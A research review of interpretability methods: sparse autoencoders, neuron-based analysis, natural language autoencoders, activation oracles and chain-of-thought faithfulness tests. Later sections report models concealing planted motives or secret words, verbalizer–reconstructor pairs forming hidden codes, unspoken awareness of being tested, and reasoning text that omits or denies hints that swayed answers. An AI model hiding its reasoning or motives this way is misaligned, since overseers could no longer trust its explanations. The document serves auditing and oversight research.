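For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 randomly chosen features, and Heap and colleagues scored the labels by fuzzing. On the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model. In a similar check on one-layer networks in 2023, Bricken's group found that label scores separated trained networks from random ones, but that result did not hold for larger models.

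The features did differ between the trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained network, features in later layers depended less on any single token, as they would if they had become more abstract. In the random networks, features at every depth responded to one or a few tokens. A feature that fires on the word "bank" is easy to label correctly, and the label will score well even though it describes the text and nothing the network learned.

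Heap and colleagues point out that an SAE on a random network may be working properly. Language is itself sparse, since most words and topics are missing from most sentences, and a random network may preserve this structure. To show this is possible, they compressed three sparse inputs into two dimensions, passed them through a small random network and still recovered three sparse outputs. On this view, the features found in a random network are real but come from the data.

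On this defence, the features may still be valid, but a high score doesn't show that the network learned anything, because it can come from the data alone. Researchers can still find evidence of learning by comparing trained and random networks directly. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way words are.

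### SAEs with partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder kept every feature's direction at its random starting value.
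- The soft-frozen decoder let each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with the starting value stayed at 0.8 or more.
- The frozen encoder kept random encoder weights, which largely fixed in advance what would activate each feature.

The comparison covered reconstruction and three other tests. The interpretability score used 200 features per SAE. Probing measured how well one feature could detect a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment. Causal editing replaced one word's feature values with another's. For example, after features from "Tokyo" replaced those of "Paris", the network should place Paris in Japan but still have its people speak French.

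The restricted SAEs nearly matched the fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

The closest matches came mainly from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction it had nothing to do with. That leaves plenty of room for learning. The versions with completely frozen parts are a stricter comparison, and they did worse on two of the tests below:

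| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (1 is perfect reconstruction) | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing with one feature (0.5 is chance) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The rows use different SAE designs and levels of sparsity, so only figures in the same row can be compared. The clearest failure is in probing, where random directions did as well as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of features still had interpretability scores above 0.7.

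They also built artificial activations from known features to count how many an SAE found. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 out of 3,200 possible directions. When some features were common and others rare, as in real networks, all four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, which looks respectable, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were the most common ones, since rebuilding a common feature reduces the error far more often. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, found three out of 3,200.

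Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, and rare features are the most likely to be missing. Korznikov and colleagues expect real features to be even harder to recover, because they are not independent of one another as the artificial ones were. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment on SAEs themselves.

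### Benchmarks and practical use

Chanin evaluated the tests in SAEBench. The two worst measure whether removing selected features has a precise effect. One of them, Spurious Correlation Removal, uses a classifier that has learned to rely on a misleading clue, such as a doctor's gender, and measures how much of that bias disappears when the SAE features linked to the clue are set to zero. On artificial data, a perfect SAE built from the known answers scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When 500 features were removed at a time, scores on both tests fell as training went on, which would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one.

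The interpretability score was more stable. Repeated runs on one SAE averaged 0.839, and a difference of more than about 0.016 between two single runs was probably real. The threshold for probing with one feature was about 0.035. Korznikov's gap of 0.03 on probing could therefore be noise, while the same gap on interpretability is probably real but small. Chanin could not check whether the interpretability score tracks the true quality of an SAE, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

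The interpretability score was stable, but it did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that could be told apart from random variation, and the interpretability score was not one of them. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. On nine other scores, a different variant came first in each of the three training runs. Someone who chose among similar designs after one run would often be choosing by luck, so a preference for readable features probably influenced the choice between neurons and SAEs more than the choice between SAEs.

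Readable features also may not be useful. Wang and colleagues found a weak correlation between SAEs' label scores and how well they steer (τ = 0.30). Ignoring ties, this means that in about 65% of pairs, the SAE with better labels also steers better. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token (τ = 0.54). It was slightly negative at about 520 active features, but with 15 SAEs at each level, that could easily be chance.

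Simpler methods have often outperformed SAEs at practical tasks. Chanin cites a study in which ordinary classifiers, trained on labelled examples, detected concepts better than SAE features did, even when data were scarce or some labels were wrong. In another, prompting and a simple average of activation differences each steered models better than SAEs did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in 2025, including on a safety-relevant detection task, and said in its report's title that it was "deprioritising SAE research".

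These comparisons do not prove that the features are unreal. A classifier trained to detect one concept learns from labelled examples, while an SAE has to represent everything in the layer without labels. An SAE could therefore describe a network correctly and still perform worse than the classifier. But researchers had hoped that finding a network's true units would make such tasks easier, and that hope has mostly not held up.

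### Features as a source of hypotheses

SAEs have a better record at suggesting what to test. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on how its features affect the output, so those effects can serve as a separate check, as Bricken and colleagues noted. If a feature seems to represent legal language, a researcher can amplify it and see whether the text becomes more legal. Researchers need such tests whatever the SAE's overall benchmark score, and a poor score does not invalidate their results.

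Some hypotheses drawn from learned features have also held up when tested on neurons. Earlier researchers had used transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's calculation, to study questions that need an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that a given city is in. The features suggested that the model first works out the state. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found small groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that carried the same steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer. This supports the hypothesis and the method that produced it, but the confirmation did not use learned features.

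Anthropic researchers reported in June 2026 that they still used SAE features when auditing new models, though with difficulty. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or particular word choices. Sparsity makes the features at one position readable, but a person still has to find the few that matter in a whole conversation.

### The return to neurons

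Arora and colleagues also challenged the claim that neurons need replacing in the first place. They looked for the units that decide whether a verb is singular or plural, as in "The parents are". They ranked the units by estimated importance, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activation. They scored the result with

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is how far the score for the right verb exceeds the score for the wrong one, in the whole model (M), with only the chosen units intact (C), or with every unit averaged (∅). If these leads were 4, 3.8 and 0, the chosen units would have a faithfulness of 0.95.

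Earlier comparisons had suggested that this took far more neurons than SAE features. Arora and colleagues traced much of the difference to what the earlier work had counted as a neuron. An MLP layer computes one activation per neuron and then mixes these activations into an output vector, and earlier researchers had treated the entries of that vector as neurons. Using the activations instead made the set of units about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating importance closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness.

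SAEs had therefore looked better partly because they were compared with a badly chosen baseline. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, whereas an SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly. Arora and colleagues kept the SAE's leftover error as an extra unit, although nobody can interpret it. However, their test covers only four kinds of sentence that test verb agreement, and it measures how few neurons the model needs for this task, not whether a person could describe each one.

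Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and argued that most neurons in modern language models can be described. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2019, Cammarata had helped find a well-known piece of evidence for superposition, a car feature in an image network that seemed to spread into dog neurons. Cammarata now calls this a misreading, because no later neuron takes that combination as input.

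According to Cammarata, much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that start responding to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron's top examples might well call them unrelated. But a looser standard for "related" means fewer neurons count as polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages of polysemantic neurons depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the reader includes, and warns against relying on a single number.

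Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report firmer measurements in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in one large model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. Judges given a neuron's written description could tell with 95% accuracy whether it would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is easy, as it was for OpenAI's neuron labels. An intervention gave better evidence. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. The study also found some neurons that were truly polysemantic.

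The 92.2% figure may not hold for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons 23 open models each had to keep for the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many for anyone to read. Another LessWrong critique, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), noted that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work on those laboratories' models.

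### What the old displays left out

Most of the evidence against neurons came from lists of the texts that activated them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also looked at what neurons add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". The texts alone would make the neuron look polysemantic, and its automated label, which was written from the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John.

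Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Because this is a percentage of cases, a neuron could still represent different concepts in different cases. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that neurons mix concepts too thoroughly to be interpreted.

The case for SAEs rested partly on how researchers had displayed neurons. Neurons that looked meaningless in lists of activating texts made more sense once researchers looked at their output. But SAE features are also easier to describe by what activates them. When Paulo's group labelled both neurons and features from activating texts, the features' labels scored far higher. It was a mistake to treat this as evidence that the network computes with features rather than neurons.

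The 2023 and 2026 studies also examined different models. The median neuron that scored 0 belonged to a one-layer model with 512 neurons, while Cammarata studied a much larger and newer one. Architecture matters too. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1, but nearly all of them were interpretable after the architecture was changed without altering the model's size or training data. The early researchers may have described their own networks correctly but generalised too far.

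Interest has shifted quickly. In November, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced pages for 8.6 million neurons from nine models. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to break models down completely into interpretable parts and towards work with nearer-term uses in safety.

Neurons will have to pass the same practical tests as SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE features had.

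## Models trained to describe activations in prose

Labels for neurons and SAE features cover one unit at a time, so a researcher still has to work out what many active units mean together. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes a whole activation vector in a few short paragraphs of English. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 and already uses it to audit models before release. Training rewards a description if a second model can rebuild the activation from it, whether or not the description is true. In tests, the descriptions carried real information, but most of their specific claims about the input were false.

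### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs a vector. Training minimises the average squared error

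L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) puts this error on a more readable scale:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance of activations from h̄ is 0.5 and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

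The verbalizer copy writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with the smallest error more likely. The reconstructor copy learns by ordinary regression on the same descriptions. Chalnev (2026) had independently published a very similar method two months earlier in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*.

One of Fraser-Taliente's examples shows the appeal. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written the next line. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and contrasts the method with SAEs, whose output trained researchers have to interpret.

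### Where the readability comes from

The loss doesn't reward readable or true text. In some early runs, the FVE rose while the verbalizer's output became garbled, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial model also helps keep the text readable. At the end of training, the verbalizer still wrote in the style of the summaries, with short paragraphs and topic headings.

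Researchers chose this design for its legibility, because nobody can use a garbled description. But Claude wrote the summaries from the text alone, without seeing any activations, so they were guesses about what the model was computing. The finished descriptions get their fluent style from those guesses.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, tested how much the guesses matter, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The main training removed it within 100 of about 780 steps, probably because descriptions have a length limit and a fixed sentence does nothing to identify an activation. They then asked Claude for summaries that were related to the text but false, and trained a second NLA on those:

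| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's summaries, before the main training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE from the verbalizer's descriptions, at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true of the text, before the main training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true of the text, at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first but made only about a tenth as many true claims. Training for reconstruction also made the normal NLA less truthful. The scores may be similar because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last word still reached an FVE of 0.67. Zhang and Turner worked with one small, older model and less data than Anthropic, and their NLAs made far fewer true claims than the one for Opus 4.6. However, the Opus NLA had a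 lower FVE, 0.61, so better reconstruction did not go with more accurate text there either.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a false description can pass this test. Suppose a verbalizer writes "Paris" whenever the activation represents Rome, and "Rome" whenever it represents Paris. The reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer and learns the swap, so it rebuilds both activations with zero loss even though every description misleads the reader.

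In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such codes in small artificial worlds where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor given the same descriptions depended far less on the coded words but still used the true claims, so the codes were specific to the pair that had trained together.

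Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. These tests would not reveal the swap of Paris and Rome, because a French translation would keep the false claim.

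False details in a description can carry much of its information about the activation. *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, a post on LessWrong, reports that about 90% of the specific claims made by an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B were unsupported by the input. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations in its descriptions with others of the same kind lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE) by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style but keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072.

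Dingeto's results for a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA seem to point the other way. Changing one specific claim at a time affected the reconstruction in only about 2% of cases. But other claims may compensate when a single one changes, and the test was insensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. In both studies, a description could help rebuild an activation even when its details were false or made no difference.

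### False claims about the input

A confabulation is an invented claim that the verbalizer presents as fact. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions from the Opus 4.6 NLA against the input and found that claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. Zhang and Turner give the figures as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, when the input was a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source the passage did not mention.

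As training went on, the descriptions became more useful for answering questions about the input and the model's behaviour, although some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy with the Opus NLA rose from 83% to 86%. The descriptions' writing quality fell steadily, and their rate of false claims stayed roughly constant.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reran the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the input. Yet a language model that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least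 96% of the time.

In one example, the input was "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description of the model's activations gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then as Scott Gellell, then as Tracy Ellzell. The description correctly indicated that the sentence revealed someone's real name, and two of the invented surnames resemble the right one. A reader could learn from it what kind of text the model was processing, but not the name.

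Lek's percentages may overstate the problem, because a correct statement about what the model expected to come next could count as unsupported if the text did not imply it. Anthropic's own figures are a better guide to the narrower question of whether claims about the text are true, and they are also low for specific claims.

There are two rough ways to tell true claims from false ones without seeing the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that, on average, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, though the difference was too noisy to judge single claims. True claims also recurred more often in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's researchers therefore read many descriptions for repeated themes and put little weight on a detail that appears once.

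### Claims about the model's thoughts

Anyone can check the claim "the text mentions a white jacket" against the text, but there is nothing similar to check "the model suspects that this is a test" against, and that is the kind of claim that makes NLAs interesting. Anthropic acknowledges that the errors people catch in claims about the input could also affect claims about reasoning, where they are harder to detect. The accuracy figures above cover only claims about the input, and nobody has an equivalent figure for claims about reasoning.

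Researchers can still test some of these claims indirectly. In the couplet example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two vectors, and the researchers added the difference between them, Δ, to the model's activation at the end of the first line:

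h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With a strong enough push, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time and some of the completions were odd. Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

The result shows that the reconstructor can translate words into directions that influence the model, but it is weaker evidence that the original description was right. Steering towards "mouse" might work even if the model had not been planning to write "rabbit". A second experiment partly addresses this. A prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made the model choose odd numbers more often than steering with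 a random vector did, so the effect did not depend on inserting the desired answer into the text. However, the model's original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the set-up, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

Other claims have led researchers to evidence they could check separately. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the answer began. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples in the training data.

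The claim that a model knows it is being tested is harder to confirm. Descriptions mentioned this in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. On seven of those ten evaluations, the model never said openly that it was being tested. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate, but it also changed the text, so a verbalizer that only recognised the style of a test would have shown the same drop. Steering the model's activations towards or away from "this is a test", while keeping the original prompts, also moved the rate as expected. This shows that the verbalizer responds to something inside the model, but not how strongly the model suspected a test. On a test about blackmail, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in its own writing.

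### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a question about an activation instead of describing it freely. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on many tasks with known answers. In a typical example from this line of work, an instruction tells an assistant to talk about quantum mechanics, and the oracle receives an activation from later in the conversation and must say what the assistant is doing. The researchers know the answer from the instruction, so training can correct false answers, which reconstruction training cannot do.

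Researchers can train oracles only on questions whose answers they already know. Questions about concealed knowledge or motives, which matter most in an audit, require the oracle to generalise. There is evidence that oracles can do this to some extent. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports the best results so far on three of four auditing tasks, although its oracles had not been trained on activations from the altered models they were auditing.

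A question can also suggest its own answer. Asking an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian gives it an obvious guess, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted has had no such hint. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points. One oracle, asked why a model had given a particular answer to a question about electronic locks, confidently invented a story about memorable brand names. However, the researchers had used a single narrow set of training questions, so better-trained oracles may do this less.

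### Attempts to reduce confabulation

The most direct remedy is to reward true claims as well as good reconstruction. The LessWrong post added a score for the share of names and numbers in a description that also appear in the input. This share rose from 0.124 to 0.417 over 800 training steps, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. An NLA can therefore make fewer false claims without losing reconstruction quality. But the score only measures string matches, so a correct name in a false sentence would still earn the reward.

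In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model judge the claims made by a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and used the judgments as a training reward. When they applied the reward throughout training, false claims became less common, mainly because the text became vaguer. For a notice about a Korean-language event with prizes from Cornell, the ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy called it an academic event "likely" in a university setting, which is true but less informative. Applying the reward only in the final 50 steps made claims more accurate with much less added vagueness.

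Their judge compared claims with the input and with likely continuations. Claims about the model's inner state did not affect the reward, because the judge could not check them. A reader who finds the checkable claims reliable may start to trust these unchecked claims too. Lek and colleagues raise a related concern, that supervision from the source text could make descriptions depart from what the activation alone contains.

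They changed the reconstruction task instead. The standard loss ignores some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, always with length 1. The best possible expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the directions that the description leaves possible. With all four directions possible, μ is zero and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2. The loss therefore gives the verbalizer no reward for a true and useful statement.

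In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also sees a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" shows that the original was "right", so training now rewards including it. On three open models, 61% to 73% of Flow-NLA's claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78% to 84% for standard NLAs, and usefulness was similar.

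Dingeto proposes training the model under study so that selected facts stay easy to read from its activations. In the artificial worlds, descriptions from new NLAs then gave those facts almost perfectly and used no codes. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, the descriptions gave the facts correctly less than half the time. A simple classifier could read the facts much more reliably and was good at spotting false claims about them. The training works only for facts that developers choose in advance, so it would not help with an unexpected motive.

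### More than the prompt reveals?

A description of a model's activations can be accurate and still give an auditor no information beyond what is in the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods of turning activations into text in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* On questions such as which currency a country uses, a Llama model given only the prompt text averaged 0.64, the same as one of the methods, a verbalizer trained to read activations. The other method scored 0.38.

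They then taught a model facts about invented people. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the people's names, the trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when they shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when they invented the attributes too. The verbalizer had mostly been guessing from its own knowledge. These methods predate NLAs, but an NLA's verbalizer is also a language model that can fill gaps with good guesses.

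Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested NLAs, activation oracles and SAEs on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 of 30 answers to 1. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour, it did no better with any of the three tools than with the transcript alone. The NLA's text usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

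NLAs did help on other tasks. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. It was almost always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. But Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger model could find the evidence there. Whether an NLA reveals more than the prompt therefore depends partly on how capable the model reading the prompt is.

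Secrets that are not in the prompt give a cleaner test. Anthropic reports that, in a contest to find a hidden motive planted in a model, auditors with NLAs succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. But the NLA had started as a copy of the altered model, so the verbalizer's own weights may already have encoded the motive. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the verbalizer read the motive from the activations, though this matters little to an auditor who only wants to find it.

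That objection does not apply to the NLAs that Bazzani and Mossing tried on models trained to conceal a secret word, because those NLAs came from the original model. The descriptions revealed secret words that were in neither the prompt nor the verbalizer's training, and more often as training continued. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the word for most such models by describing how the altered model's activations differed from the original's.

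Recovering a model's reasons from its activations has proved harder than recovering words. When Bazzani and Mossing used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, results stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

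## Chain of thought read as an account of reasoning

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. It comes from the model under study and anyone can read it, whereas a natural language autoencoder needs extra trained models to put activations into words. Researchers first asked models to think step by step because this improved their answers, but people soon began to read the text as an explanation of those answers. Tests since 2023 have found that a CoT often leaves out something that changed the answer. It can still reveal a lot, especially when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing anything down.

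### Why better answers don't make a better explanation

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its input for the next. The model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it may not be able to solve a long problem in one step. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in later steps.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from AQuA, a set of algebra problems. In an invented country, 30% of people own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had to say what share of the population owns at least four. It wrote that 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and chose 7.2%. Writing out its reasoning raised the model's accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%.

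Such a gain shows that writing helped, but not that the text describes how the model reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues considered three other possibilities:

- The model had already settled on an answer, and the text justifies it afterwards (post-hoc reasoning).
- The extra tokens help by giving the model more room to calculate, whatever they say.
- The wording carries information that the model can use but a person cannot see.

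A chain of thought could also be part of the model's calculation and still omit something important, such as a clue in the question that swayed the model. Detecting such omissions requires a different kind of test.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 reasoning texts for each question, averaging four sentences each.

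"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" tests for post-hoc reasoning by cutting each chain of thought off after every sentence and making the model answer immediately. It then plots how often the early answer matches the final one as the model sees more of the text. The area over that curve measures how much the model relied on the text. Suppose the early answer matches 40% of the time with no text, 60% with half of it and 100% with all of it. The average height of the curve is 0.65, so the area over it is 0.35. If the text never changed the answer, the area would be 0.

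A second test put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. In the TV problem, the mistake was changing 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct answer, so it was clearly using the text.

| Questions | Area over the curve, text cut short | Area over the curve, mistake added | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT |
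|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. How much the chain of thought improved accuracy was a poor predictor of how much the model relied on it. On LogiQA, it hardly improved accuracy, but the model relied on it more than on any other task except AQuA.

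Lanham and colleagues found little support for the other two possibilities. Replacing the text with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so extra tokens alone did not help. However, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments in which models did benefit from meaningless tokens, particularly after being trained to use them. To test whether the wording carried hidden information, Lanham and colleagues had a model paraphrase the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same.

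Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, reliance fell as the models grew and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues describe this as less faithful reasoning, but the test can't establish that, because a model that doesn't need to write out a sum may still describe its method correctly. They acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that a model can rely on reasoning that is unfaithful.

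They also had no separate way to find out what the model's real reasoning was. Barez and colleagues point out that an edited CoT may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer could change because the text is strange rather than because the deleted step mattered.

### Clues the text does not mention

The best-known tests add a clue to the question and check whether the CoT mentions it. In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models prompts in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The reasoning never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

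Agarwal and colleagues show how convincing a model's explanations can be with an example that asks whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that a player like Silva could well take one. When the options were swapped, so that B was "implausible", it chose B again and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws, not midfielders. A reader who saw only one of these explanations would have little reason to suspect that the option's letter had influenced the answer.

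Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) planted more direct hints, such as a statement that the answer is C. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Tests of this kind count only cases where the hint appears to have changed the answer. If a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint on 50 of those, its acknowledgement rate is 50 out of 200, or 25%.

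How often models mention hints depends on the hints and on how the researchers ask. In a study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's specialised reasoning training, mentioned them only 7% of the time. Training a model to reason at length may make it more likely to mention hints, but R1 still left out many of them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also mentions cases in which reasoning models denied seeing a hint that they had used.

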